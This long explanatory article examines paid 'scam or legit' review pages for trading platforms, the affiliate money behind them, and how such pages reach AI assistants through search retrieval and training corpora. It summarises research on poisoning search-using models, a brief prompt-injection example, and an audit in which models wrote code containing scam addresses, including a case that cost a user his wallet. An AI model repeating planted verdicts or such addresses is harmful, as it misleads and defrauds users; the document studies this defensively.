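# Paid promotional web pages and what language models say about scams

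## What is a "scam or legit" page, and how does a language model come to read it?

A "scam or legit" page, or paid review page, looks like an independent review of a financial service, most often an online trading platform, but its publisher either takes payment from the service or earns a commission on readers who sign up. Its title is the question a wary customer would type into a search box, and the publisher answers it in the service's favour. Some of the promoted services operate without a licence, and regulators have called some of them fraudulent.

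Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, read these pages along with the rest of the web, and an assistant may repeat the paid verdict to a user as its own conclusion. In OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, the company's threat investigator Jack Stubbs estimates that around 15 million ChatGPT messages a month are "scam checks". The answers often help. IBTimes UK's *Saved by ChatGPT* tells of a widow who had already lost heavily to an investment fraud and asked ChatGPT about it when the scammer wanted more. By then there was plenty of evidence to judge, including withdrawals that would not go through and a boyfriend who kept talking about investments. Someone who has only a platform's name gives the assistant much less to work with, so the answer depends on what other people have written about that name.

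### One platform, several reviews, very little independent writing

Suppose a person in Dublin asks an assistant whether Arbionis, a trading platform that supposedly uses AI, is legitimate. The assistant searches the web. One page it could find, *Arbionis Platform Review! SCAMOr Real Deal?*, is on a subdomain of Bournemouth University. Its unnamed reviewer claims to have "an open mind", decides that Arbionis "appears to be legitimate" and credits it with "regulatory compliance". Another page, *Arbionis App Trading Reviews 2025*, is at a web address that contains a construction firm's name. A third, *Arbionis Platform Trading Review 2025*, is on a site with no obvious connection to finance.

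The pages agree, but their shared wording suggests they were not written independently. The Bournemouth page and the construction firm's page have the same paragraph on trading alerts and "multi-asset" investing, word for word, and the Bournemouth page shares its advice on choosing a platform with the other site. *Arbionis Review 2025*, on yet another domain, comes from a different template, and several of its sentences still have "Trading Bot" where the product's name should be. It is unclear how the text reached a university's subdomain.

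Regulators have reached a very different view. Finansinspektionen's *Investor alert* (2025) reported that the Swedish authority could not establish that Arbionis is a real company, and that Arbionis had no authorisation even in the country where it claims to be based. *ARBIONIS-BE.COM*, from Belgium's FSMA, described that website as a fraudulent trading platform that used false testimonials from celebrities, some of them dead. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Arbionis* (2026) followed on 10 July 2026, fourteen months after the Swedish warning. Before that date, the assistant would have had to find a foreign regulator's notice, connect it to the question from Dublin, and give it more weight than a few favourable reviews.

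### The anatomy of the page

The cryptocurrency site Coin Insider publishes many pages of this type, and its *Aivora Trade Review 2026* has nearly all the usual parts. The title ends "Is It Legit Or A Scam?". The page has an overall score of 95 out of 100 directly below the title, along with five ratings for things like security and customer support, a short paragraph headed "Verdict", and a "Register Now" form offering a free personal account manager to anyone who registers through Coin Insider. The minimum deposit is €250. The verdict mentions a demo account for "risk-free practice", but in the set-up steps the demo comes after the deposit. Near the end, a list of frequently asked questions has separate questions about whether Aivora Trade is a scam, whether it is fake and whether it is legit. The first answer describes it as "unquestionably legitimate".

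The page mixes praise with caveats. The writer denies rumours that Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk back the platform, admits that the people behind it are anonymous, complains about the missing mobile app, and advises readers to invest only what they can afford to lose. These concessions make the text resemble a real review without harming the service. The reasoning is circular on the most important point, who owns the platform. The writer calls the ownership "a mystery" but says the platform's "comprehensive online evaluations speak to its credibility", and those evaluations presumably include pages like this one.

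A CoinJournal review with the heading "Our Investigation Result: Trader AI Seems Legitimate!" also excuses anonymity. The reviewer concedes that hidden management is usually a red flag but calls it normal in crypto. The reviewer says the review aggregates tests, reviews and testimonies from across the web, so earlier promotion can count as evidence for later promotion. The reviewer also mentions that a Google search brings up as many as four Trader AI websites that are almost certainly scams. Finanstilsynet's *Trader AI / trader-ai-platform.org*, a notice from the Norwegian regulator, passes on a British warning about one site using the name. If a person or a model concludes only that "Trader AI is legitimate", that conclusion leaves out which website the verdict was about.

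Coin Insider's *Botaratrex Review 2026*, *Arabgurufin Review 2026* and *Måne Fundexis Review 2026* all have the same five ratings as the Aivora page, in the same order: 4.9, 4.7, 4.6, 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5. Those ratings average 94.8%, yet the overall scores are 93, 96 and 93. It is hard to see how separate tests of four products could produce these results. None of this is evidence that the four services are dishonest. The ratings would look the same whether or not the services were honest, so they don't help a reader who is trying to find out.

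If a page has a disclosure, it tends to be easy to miss. The Botaratrex review mentions "our collaboration with Botaratrex" in the middle of the sign-up instructions. One copy of the Arbionis text has a note saying that the publisher may earn commission from links but that this does not affect the content. It also has a disclaimer in the name of The Tribune, although the page is not on that newspaper's site, so the disclaimer was evidently copied along with the article. That copy is on the domain of a community news site for Medford, Massachusetts. *7 Years of InsideMedford.com* (2014) describes the site as "a labor of love" run by a resident, with over 40,000 visitors a month at the time.

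Even a real test with a favourable result would be weak evidence that a platform is legitimate. The FCA, the British regulator, explains in *Online trading scams* (2019) that most victims report some returns at first and are then encouraged to invest more; later the returns stop and the firm suspends the account. An honest reviewer who put €250 into a fraudulent platform and withdrew it a week later might therefore be satisfied. In *Think €250 Is a Small Test Investment?*, Kirui (2025) reported a warning from Belgian authorities that frauds begin with a deposit of this size, although an honest service could ask for the same amount.

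In the trade behind these pages, an affiliate is a marketer whom a service pays for each customer, deposit or contact detail delivered. A sponsored article is advertising text that a news site or press-release wire runs for a fee, with or without a clear label. Search engine optimisation (SEO) means shaping pages and links so that the pages rank high in search results. Generative engine optimisation (GEO), a newer practice, means shaping web content so that AI assistants cite it or repeat its claims.

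The two crafts overlap a good deal. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) identifies five features that make models more likely to retrieve and cite a page, including an early summary, statistics and safety guidance. The Aivora review has a summary at the top, figures throughout and advice on risk, though its writer may not have had language models in mind. Some operators may well start writing for models deliberately. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, describes owners of spam websites who are losing visitors to chatbots, and suggests that they could also use their sites and social media bots to influence the information chatbots have.

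### Two routes into an answer

A page can reach a model through its training corpus, the body of text, mostly crawled from the web, from which the model learns. During training, software repeatedly has the model predict the next piece of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve the prediction. A review in the corpus changes those weights slightly. This leaves the model with a tendency to continue certain questions in certain ways, but it does not normally keep the page as a document it can look up later.

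The other route is retrieval, which is used by search assistants, language models that search the web to answer questions. The assistant turns the user's question into search queries, receives a list of pages, and opens some of them. The text of those pages goes into the model's input with the question, and the model uses it to write an answer, usually with links. The model reads the review just before it replies, and its weights do not change.

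AI companies run separate software for training and for search. OpenAI's GPTBot crawler collects pages that may be used for training, its OAI-SearchBot crawler collects pages for ChatGPT's search features, and its ChatGPT-User agent opens pages when a user's question calls for it. Anthropic divides the work the same way among ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. Website owners can allow one and refuse another through robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. But if a site allows both of OpenAI's crawlers, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search.

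A search assistant can retrieve a review almost as soon as it is published, whereas training can only bring it to a later model, because a corpus closes before training ends. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) describes a Chinese television exposé of March 2026 in which GEO operators seeded fake reviews and got a fake brand into the top recommendations of mainstream assistants "within hours". Speed matters a great deal with trading platforms because their names are often new and can change. The Botaratrex review itself notes that the service has changed its name over the years. Researchers use the term "data void" for cases where hardly anyone but the promoter has written about a name. In these cases, the model has probably learned nothing about the name in training and has only the search results to rely on.

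A claim that a model retrieves is also easier to trace than one it learned in training. When Guerra and colleagues planted single pages on obscure topics, the planted material appeared in 31% of answers, and the assistant linked to the page in nearly all of those. A user who clicks the link can see where the claim came from, though seldom who paid for it. A claim learned in training comes with no such link, and even the developer would have trouble saying which of many millions of pages produced it.

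Corrections also affect search and trained models differently. If a host deletes a bad review, or a search provider drops it, later searches can leave it out. OpenAI says its search systems take about 24 hours to adjust to a change in robots.txt. Anthropic says that blocking ClaudeBot signals that a site's "future materials" should be excluded from training, but this doesn't change what a model has already learned. Changing that takes further training or a new model, though a developer can sometimes keep the error out of an answer by giving the model better evidence when the question is asked. Robots.txt is also under the site owner's control, and owners have different motives. Bournemouth University has every reason to remove an Arbionis review from its subdomain, but an affiliate who earns money from sign-ups wants the page read and has no reason to remove it.

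Training and retrieved pages can both affect a model's final answer. Luo and Chen found that fake products influenced models less in categories where the models had already learned the real brands, so what a model learned in training affects how much a retrieved page can change its answer.

### False evidence and its neighbours

Paid reviews differ from prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the model in a web page, such as an order to disregard the user's request and recommend a particular product. In prompt injection, the model's mistake is following those instructions. A paid review contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for commands will find nothing to remove. The model does what the user asked, reads the sources and reports what they contain, and its answer is wrong because the sources are wrong. Luo and Chen required the polluted pages in their experiment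 to read as ordinary user-written text with no instructions in them. A page can also mix true and false information. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) used a model to write test pages whose background facts were verifiable and whose falsehoods concerned only the target of the promotion.

A person doing the same research could fall for the same pages, but Guerra and colleagues point out that search results at least show the odd mix of sites, which an assistant's prose hides. Someone who saw endorsements of a trading platform on both a university subdomain and a construction firm's website might become suspicious.

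A model can also make up a web address by assembling a plausible name for a site it has never seen, even if no promoter has published anything. Other dangerous addresses come from training. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) showed that models can put malicious addresses into computer code in response to ordinary requests from programmers. It is often impossible to tell from outside where an address came from. InternetUA's *Користувач втратив $2,1 млн після фішингового посилання з відповіді ChatGPT* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency user who reported losing about $2.1 million after following a link in a ChatGPT answer, but it does not establish whether the model invented the address or found it.

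Cloned shops and planted customer-service numbers both rely on a false identity. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes a test in which the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about some 151 brands. All three showed some sites that impersonated real retailers or traded under the names of defunct ones. In these cases there is, or was, a genuine company, and a careful assistant can compare the suspect address or number with the real one. With Arbionis there may be no genuine company to use for comparison, but an assistant can check whether a regulator has authorised the firm or warned against it. The FCA keeps public tools for both, its Firm Checker and its Warning List.

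## Who pays for these pages, and why do they rank so well?

Customers' deposits ultimately fund paid review pages. A trading platform can leave finding customers to affiliates, who cover their own costs until they receive a commission. An affiliate network lists the platform's terms, recruits affiliates and passes on their pay.

*Partnërka in Crime* (Le Pochat, Ballard and colleagues) describes how a sale works. The network gives the affiliate a link containing an identifying code, which the affiliate can put on a website, in an email or in an advertisement. Anyone who clicks the link arrives at the platform's sign-up page. When a customer pays, the platform reports the code to the network and pays it a commission plus a service fee. The network keeps the fee and passes the commission to the affiliate. Some contracts pay for contact details alone, and others give the affiliate a percentage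 of what the customer spends over time. A review with a "Register Now" button suits any of these terms. If the review talks a reader out of registering, the affiliate earns nothing, so a harsh verdict makes commercial sense only when the page sends the reader to something else.

A commission doesn't make a review dishonest or a service bad. Amazon and eBay run affiliate programmes, and Le Pochat and colleagues removed nearly 300,000 offers they judged legitimate before studying the rest. They kept doubtful cases, so the roughly 450,000 offers they call deceptive probably include some honest services.

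Sponsored articles involve another payment, to the site that sells the space. Other sites may then republish the text. The Arbionis article on the Inside Medford domain has a clause that lets "authorized partners" republish it and frees them from liability for "any user outcome". Such an arrangement could explain how the same paragraphs end up on unrelated sites, but we can't tell from it who paid.

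### What a depositor is worth

Le Pochat and colleagues gathered their offers over more than four years from 23 search engines that affiliates use to compare terms. The median commission was $2.60 across all products, including diet pills, dating sites and phone apps, but $582.50 for offers with "Bitcoin" in the name. The usual minimum deposit on such platforms was $250, so some of them were paying more for a customer than the customer had deposited.

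The "Scam Empire" files show how that can be profitable. A source gave these 1.9 terabytes of internal documents and recorded calls to Swedish Television, which shared them with the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists. *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans* (Stocks, Mannering and colleagues, 2025) reports that two groups of call centres persuaded at least 32,000 people to "invest" at least $275 million. The files include marketing accounts. According to Daily Maverick's *Scam Empire (Part One)* (2025), the larger group's standard rate was at least $750 for each new depositor. *THE HUNT* (2025), by Qurium, a Swedish organisation that traces the infrastructure behind online abuse, puts it at $1,000 and adds rates for particular countries.

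| What the affiliate delivers | Commission | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A customer for a "Bitcoin" offer | $582.50 (median) | Le Pochat and colleagues |
| A customer for a "crypto" offer | $550 (median) | Le Pochat and colleagues |
| A customer for a "casino" offer | $87.50 (median) | Le Pochat and colleagues |
| Contact details of someone who wants a loan | $11 (median) | Le Pochat and colleagues |
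| A first deposit from South Africa | $800 | Daily Maverick |
| A first deposit from Spain | $1,250 | Qurium |
| A first deposit from Canada | about $1,100 | Daily Maverick |
| A first deposit from Canada | $1,350 | Qurium |

At Qurium's rate of $1,000 commission per new depositor, the call centre loses $750 on a customer who deposits $250 and stops. Its profit comes from people who keep depositing. Daily Maverick found that first deposits made up half of all deposits in 2024, but follow-up deposits accounted for 97% of the value. If the average first deposit was $250 (an assumption based on the usual minimum), each new depositor brought in about $8,300 on average. The totals for the whole leak give a similar figure of about $8,600. Qurium's expected average of at least $14,000 looks high by comparison. On the $8,300 estimate, a $1,000 commission takes 12% of the money, which fits Qurium's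 finding that at least a tenth of the takings went on marketing. Customers in the larger group deposited $247 million and withdrew only $7 million.

OCCRP's *Scam Empire Investigation Spurs Official Probe in Georgia* (2025) reports that one operation paid marketers more than $10.3 million for leads in the first seven months of 2023 and at least $7.3 million in the same months of 2024. One marketer, Cryp, made over €800,000, according to Financial Mirror. Most of this money paid for social media advertisements with fake celebrity endorsements, though Qurium also found hundreds of articles on the publishing platform Medium that led readers to the scams. The files are therefore good evidence of what a depositor is worth to an affiliate, but much weaker evidence of how much money goes into written reviews.

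The number of readers a review needs to pay for itself depends on four figures. We assume that the review costs $500 to write and place, and that 2% of its readers register. The other two figures are sourced. The median commission is $582.50, and Qurium found that 7% of the people who registered went on to deposit.

- To recover $500, the affiliate needs 500 ÷ 582.50, or about 0.86 deposits.
- At 7%, that takes about 12 registrations.
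- At 2%, it takes about 610 readers.

The 7% comes from a fraud network whose call centres rang people relentlessly, so an ordinary affiliate might do worse. If only one reader in 200 registered, the page would need about 2,450 readers. Even that isn't many for a page that can stay online for years, so a name with a few hundred searches a month can be worth reviewing. At the casino rate of $87.50, with everything else as in the first case, the page would need about 4,100 readers.

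### Bitcoin Trader and the Associated Press

The trade was well established by 2020. In July of that year, Australian officials listed Bitcoin Trader among "fake websites currently posing as cryptocurrency trading bots", as OCCRP's *Down the Bitcoin Funnel* (2020) reported. OCCRP found dozens of paid press releases for Bitcoin Trader and similar names on the website of the Associated Press (AP), one of the world's largest news agencies. According to one release, a $250 deposit would yield a profit of $800. Another called Bitcoin Trader a "trusted trading platform", and Google displayed that release in its highlighted answer box when somebody searched for "Bitcoin Trader".

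An AP spokesman defended the practice by saying that the agency makes clear that such releases are paid content. A Google spokesman said the highlighted answers "will never be perfect". Both statements may be true, but AP's label was on AP's own page, so it is of little help to someone who reads only an extract on Google's. Google's software gave the text the standing of AP's news reporting, even though it was paid content.

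OCCRP reported that even suspicious people who searched for "bitcoin trader scam" could see an advertisement for a review site that gave Bitcoin Trader five stars. Review sites bought these positions by bidding on search terms. OCCRP estimated that four of the biggest spenders on Bitcoin-related terms in 2020 spent close to $20 million between them that year. Two of the four were review sites that gave trading robots high marks.

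Ingrid Hernvall, a Swedish ceramic artist who lost over $300,000, looked up her broker before she paid anything. She found a lot of praise, including an article that said a well-known Estonian technology firm owned the company. She told OCCRP that this was "one of the things that made me dare to invest".

OCCRP's reporters also tested the products being reviewed by registering on 20 pages that promised automated trading. Each time they ended up with one or more brokers, and nobody mentioned the trading software again. When a journalist who had signed up to a site called Bitcoin Code asked about the robot, the broker answered that it was "just marketing". A review that scores such a robot on speed or ease of use is therefore scoring a form that collects contact details for brokers. Qurium found the same arrangement in the later leak, where affiliates advertised generic names such as "Quantum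 AI" and hid the names of the call centres' own platforms.

One of the companies in the 2020 investigation was Finixio, a London marketing firm founded two years earlier by Adam Grunwerg. It ran 15 websites that promoted cryptocurrency and other investments but listed only five on its homepage. One of the unlisted sites was a review site that praised Bitcoin Revolution, which was also named in the Australian warning. Reporters who followed links in Finixio's marketing emails were enrolled with several brokers, two of them offshore firms subject to British warnings. Grunwerg replied that Finixio worked only with regulated companies and had no direct relationship with those two. He also said, "There are tons of fully regulated brokers using these types of funnels." OCCRP's reporting partly supports this, since brokers with Cypriot licences had found customers this way, so a broker's licence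 is weak evidence that the page promoting it is honest.

By 2024 the networks had become easier to trace. In *Tell of Spring*, Lundstrom and Harper started from a fake newspaper article about a Filipino politician and traced where its sign-up form sent people's details. The destination changed over time, and within a few weeks forms behind the same web domain had sent details to three affiliate networks: TrafficOn, Supreme Media and ROI Collective. They also followed a trail of more than 400 Medium articles and concluded that one affiliate seemed to rely on Medium's high Google ranking to reach its victims. GetLinked, whose tracking software appeared in the chain, replied that its terms forbid illegal activity and that it has no part in its clients' dealings with affiliates.

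### Clickout Media

Finixio is also the trading name of Clickout Media, which the journalism trade title Press Gazette investigated at length. Buying a website is the most direct way to borrow its reputation, and *The SEO parasites buying, exploiting and ultimately killing online newsbrands* (Waugh, 2026) describes how Clickout did this. The buyer often stayed anonymous. One owner sold his sports site in 2024 to a man with "little digital footprint", promptly received the full price, and did not know that Clickout was behind the deal. A former employee said Clickout owned up to 300 sites. In the year to September 2024, the company declared a loss of £3 million on turnover of £40 million.

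Former staff told Waugh that casino articles then began to appear among the usual ones. Some writers kept their usual subjects, which they believed was meant to preserve the site's reputation, while others had to write about casinos. Pay could be as low as $1,200 a month for eight articles a day, or about $7 an article if the month has 21 working days. Then AI-written articles appeared under the names of invented reporters with generated portraits, and recently Clickout seems to have moved towards replacing its writers altogether. Techopedia, a technology site, shifted to casino reviews and cryptocurrency investments. Press Gazette's *Staff journalists sacked and misleadingly replaced with AI writers* notes that Clickout's name rarely appears on the sites it acquires, so a reader who compares two of them may well take them for separate opinions.

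Sites put in this effort because casinos pay them well for players. Kristoffer Holten, a Danish search specialist who Waugh says is believed to have links to the business, explained the model on a podcast in 2023. Casinos pay either a fixed fee or a share of revenue, which can reach 35% of what the gamblers lose. At that rate, a site can earn up to £350 from a player who loses £1,000, and it continues to earn from any further losses. Holten said the company put the money into "buying up large new sites", at up to a few million dollars each, and turning them into casino and crypto sites.

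Vince Nero, a marketing director at BuzzStream, told Waugh that established sites with high authority rank more easily for a given search term, so marketers look for such a site and get their content onto it. In the extreme form, they place unrelated promotional pages on a trusted site to borrow its search ranking. Google calls this site reputation abuse, and others call it parasite SEO. Google penalised Techopedia for it in 2024. In March 2026 it appeared to drop Esports Insider and Videogamer, two more Clickout sites, from its search index, and many of their staff lost their jobs. Clickout typically abandons a site after a penalty. Nero said most such sites are run for "quick wins", so their owners may simply accept a penalty after a year or two as part of the business.

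Google then briefly removed the investigation from its search results. Waugh's article came out on 25 March 2026, but by 30 March it no longer appeared in a search for its exact headline, because somebody had filed a copyright complaint under American law. *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results* (Ponsford, 2026) quotes the complaint, which accused Press Gazette of copying an article from The Verge "word for word", although The Verge had not filed it. Google also removed a follow-up by the trade site Search Engine Land after a similar complaint. Google restored Press Gazette's article on 31 March and, according to PPC Land's *Google reinstates articles exposing Clickout Media after bogus DMCA takedowns*, accepted that the complaints had no merit.

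In June, an entity called DRF Corp had another Press Gazette article about Clickout removed from Google search, this time by claiming that Press Gazette had copied a Reddit post about casinos (Ponsford, 2026, *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search*). Ponsford doesn't establish who was behind either complaint. For days at a time, people searching about Clickout could find its websites more easily than the reporting on them. Qurium describes a more direct form of pressure, saying that TrafficOn's parent company asked two co-authors of the 2024 report to withdraw it to avoid a lawsuit. The report stayed online.

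A byline is also a weak guide to where an article came from. In *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* (Waugh, 2026), the freelance writer Ben Touati described AI-written articles that appeared under his name after Clickout made him redundant. *Press Gazette finds four more crypto writers it cannot verify exist* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Forbes, Entrepreneur and CIO had all run pieces by finance and crypto writers whose existence Press Gazette could not confirm.

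### Two verdicts against the record

CoinJournal's favourable review of Trader AI and the British warning that Finanstilsynet relayed may be about different operators, so the warning doesn't prove the review wrong. OCCRP found that different people ran Bitcoin Revolution from many web addresses, and the same could happen with a name as generic as Trader AI.

That ambiguity is useful to a promoter. The CoinJournal reviewer concedes that online opinion of Trader AI is mixed, but explains that "many people mistake several fakes and scams for the real bot", while assuming that the glowing reviews come from genuine users. By this reasoning, no complaint could count against the product. The review also seems careless, since in its example of a profitable trade the price of Bitcoin "rises" from $30,000 to $25,000. One of the alternatives it recommends is Bitcoin Code, the name under which OCCRP's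 reporter had met the "just marketing" broker, though the operator may again be different.

Coin Insider has contradicted itself about the trading bot Coin GPT. Its *Coin GPT Review 2024* gives the bot 97 out of 100 and calls it "entirely authentic and not a scam", but its *Coin GPT Review 2026* gives it 37. The 2024 review admits that the bot's exact ownership is unknown. Its writer also claims to have followed Coin GPT since a pilot version in June 2018, several years before ChatGPT made the term "GPT" familiar to the public.

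The details make it hard to believe that the product got worse. In 2024 the reviewer praised Coin GPT for adding leverage, meaning trades with borrowed money, but the 2026 page lists the lack of leveraged markets as a fault. The 2026 page also scores deposits and withdrawals 1.7 out of 5 because of "inconsistent transaction speeds", yet elsewhere the writer reports that both went through smoothly and without delays. The writer also claims a 6.7% return in two weeks, which would be spectacular, and calls it "fairly standard".

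The business terms are no clearer. The earlier reviewer refers to "our partnership with Coin GPT". The later one denies having any affiliate links or financial incentives, but the page still has the "Register Now" form. It also sends readers to "alternatives" with names like Zenlux Bitrow and Echeleon Yield. These may pay better, or Coin GPT may have stopped paying. A page can give a product a low score and still be trying to sell something, so it would be a mistake to treat the 2026 page as an independent warning about Coin GPT.

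### A name that nobody else has written about

A promoter who invents a platform's name knows what people will type into a search box, and can have reviews ready on the day the platform opens. Nobody else has a reason to write about it yet, and journalists don't investigate every new trading site. When someone searches for the made-up name, the search engine has to return whatever pages contain it. The promoter's reviews may have no competing pages to outrank, so they may not need the help of a borrowed reputation.

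Independent writing starts when something goes wrong, which takes time. Hernvall took four months to realise she had been cheated. A victim may then complain about the broker who took the money, but the broker's name is often different from the one in the advertisement, so people searching for the advertised name don't find the complaint. Some operators also try to delay the official record. Daily Maverick describes staff guidelines at one platform in which a manager wanted agents to send unhappy customers to an ombudsman rather than the regulator, because the regulator could suspend licences. One authority may also act long before another. The Swedish and Irish warnings about Arbionis were fourteen months apart.

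By that point the operator can change the name. OCCRP's *These 81 investment platforms were part of a scam network* counted 81 platform names in one network, and customers of most of them got back about 2% of their money. The FCA's Warning List had 17,625 entries in March 2026, and the newest included Miroth Asset Forge and Linney-FX, which few people outside the regulator would have had reason to mention. Each new name starts with a clean record, and the promoter is again the first to write about it.

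An honest start-up also begins with an unfamiliar name and a few favourable pages that it probably paid for, so a lack of independent writing does not prove fraud. It does mean that a dozen favourable reviews of a new platform may add almost nothing to its own advertising, and that the most useful facts, such as whether customers can withdraw large sums, may not be written down anywhere.

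## What do models learn from promotional pages in their training data?

When a promoter publishes a dozen reviews of a platform with an invented name, AI companies' crawlers can collect them. A model can learn from these pages only if they end up in its training data. Developers discard most of what they crawl, but their cleaning software mainly tests for odd formatting, repetition and poor writing. It does not check who paid for a page, so a fluent paid review has a fair chance of getting through.

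### From a web page to a training corpus

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, built a corpus by the usual steps and examined its contents. They started with pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and used software to extract 1.64 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. Extraction keeps a page's words but drops its code, including affiliate links, which are often the clearest sign that a review is advertising. The "Register Now" button on a Coin Insider page would become two ordinary words, while a phrase like "our collaboration with Botaratrex" would survive.

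Next, the researchers applied simple rules that delete pages with strange surface features, such as unusual word lengths or a lot of repetition. These rules catch lists of keywords, but a review written in normal sentences looks like any other article.

They then removed duplicates, which limits what a promoter gains by posting one article on many sites, but one copy usually remains, and reworded versions can too. The Arbionis reviews that share whole paragraphs might be reduced to one, while the review from a different template would remain. Removing duplicates also hides a clue, because someone who later found the surviving review in the corpus could not tell that the same text had appeared on both a university subdomain and a construction firm's site.

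The rules and the removal of duplicates left 200 billion tokens, about 12% of the original text. Many developers then score the remaining pages for quality and keep the best. Wettig and colleagues compared two such filters. FineWeb-Edu is a small model that rates how educational a page is. DCLM-fasttext gives high scores to pages worded like a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Neither filter checks facts. DCLM-fasttext might favour reviews that a language model wrote, such as Clickout's later articles, though the researchers did not test this.

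In the last step, mixing, developers decide how much of each kind of text to use. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture for each of two standard tests. The predicted mixture contained almost no spam or user reviews for a test of exam knowledge, and 1.3% of each for a test of everyday common sense. Neither test measures whether a model can recognise a dishonest review, so developers who tune the mixture this way remove promotional text only when doing so improves the scores.

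### How much of the corpus is promotional?

Wettig and colleagues also sorted the 200 billion tokens into 24 page formats. They had a large language model label sample pages and trained a small, cheap classifier to imitate it. These are the formats in which a paid review could plausibly end up, with their shares before and after each quality filter:

| Format | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
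|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organisation's news, including press releases | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Article in the form of a list | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Spam and advertising | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Frequently asked questions | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Spam and advertising still made up about 4.4 billion tokens of the cleaned corpus. Most of that has nothing to do with finance, and many paid reviews are probably in other categories, because the classifier has no category for them. Its spam category covers keyword stuffing and short advertisements, and its "user review" category covers the sort of comments people leave on Yelp or TripAdvisor. The classifier might label the Aivora review a product page, and it might label a review a personal blog if the reviewer describes depositing €250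 and withdrawing it a week later.

We therefore can't work out the share of paid reviews from these figures. Adding up the rows would be misleading, since most personal blogs and product pages are presumably what they appear to be. The table does show that both filters remove most product pages, but DCLM-fasttext slightly increases the share of personal blogs, so a promoter who writes in the first person has a better chance of getting through.

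Checking sites by hand would not be practical either. About 18,500 domain names had more than 1,000 pages each in the corpus, and another 14.7 million had fewer. An unfamiliar site with three trading reviews would be in the second group.

### A theft and an audit

The best evidence that models absorb scam material from the web concerns computer code. *Scam2Prompt* grew out of a theft in November 2024. A man asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a cryptocurrency token. The first versions were harmless. Then he specified that the script had to buy from Pump.fun, a real trading platform with no official way for outside programs to trade on it. ChatGPT wrote code that sent a scam address his wallet's private key, which gives complete control of the money in the wallet. He spent several rounds fixing errors in the script with ChatGPT's help. Within 30 minutes of running it, he had lost about $2,500.

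The scammers had published documentation for their service on GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and other sites that programmers trust. Its wording closely matched the user's request, and no official service matched that request. Someone promoting a newly invented platform name has the same advantage.

The researchers attribute the address to training data, but this is uncertain. Pump.fun opened in January 2024, after the October 2023 cutoff they list for GPT-4o's training data, so ChatGPT may have used a newer model or found the address by searching.

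Their audit is better evidence, because it tested models without web search. The researchers took two public blocklists of scam sites and found 28,570 pages that were still readable. Three language models read each page and wrote short programming requests that its contents could satisfy, about 265,000 in all. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote code for these requests. The researchers checked every web address in the code with three security services and counted an address as malicious if any of the three flagged it. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code.

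The four models, trained by three companies, all produced addresses on the same 2,029 malicious domains. The researchers conclude that the companies had collected the same scam pages from the web. That is plausible, but some of the overlap has a simpler explanation. Many requests named the scam site, and a model can produce a working address by adding "api" to a name it has just read. When one request mentioned a Bitcoin-mixing site, for example, GPT-4o-mini added "api" to the site's name.

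The requests that did not name a scam site are therefore more informative. Later models answered 1,035 of these with addresses on 1,853 malicious domains, 1,105 of which were not in the original blocklists. So many domains are hard to explain unless the models saw them in training, though a model could invent a plausible address that a scammer happens to own. Nobody inspected the companies' training data to check.

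### The 1,377 hardest requests

To test newer models, the researchers started with the 3,150 requests (1.2% of the total) that had led all four earlier models to write malicious code. They kept every request that did not name a scam site and a sample of those that did, then removed any that were not real programming tasks. They gave the remaining 1,377 requests to seven models released in 2025.

| Model | Malicious code, all requests | Malicious code, completed requests | Refused |
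|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 22.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 24.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 37.8% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 44.1% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 47.9% | 0.9% |

Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead comes from refusing two in five requests. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, its difference from GPT-5 was no longer statistically significant.

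The researchers chose these requests because four other models had failed on them, and they describe the set as a stress test. Such requests are likely to be harder than usual for GPT-5 too, so its 22% rate is not the chance that a programmer who asks it for help will get a scam address. The 4.24% isn't an everyday rate either, since every request in the audit started from a scam page. If one in a thousand ordinary coding requests resembled those in the audit, about one program in 24,000 would contain a malicious address. Nobody has measured the real proportion, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

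The researchers' follow-up shows how much the selection of requests matters. All 1,377 requests had originally drawn malicious code from GPT-4o, but when the researchers ran them on GPT-4o again in November 2025, 50.04% did. They suggest that OpenAI had updated the model. Chance may also have played a part, because requests chosen for drawing malicious code once will include some that usually don't.

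The researchers then gave GPT-4o web search and told it to check whether the addresses in its code were safe, and the rate fell to 29.41%. Since they made both changes together, we can't tell how much each contributed. In many of the remaining failures, the search found nothing about the address and the model used it anyway. General safety filters did worse. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of 3,452 malicious programs, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%.

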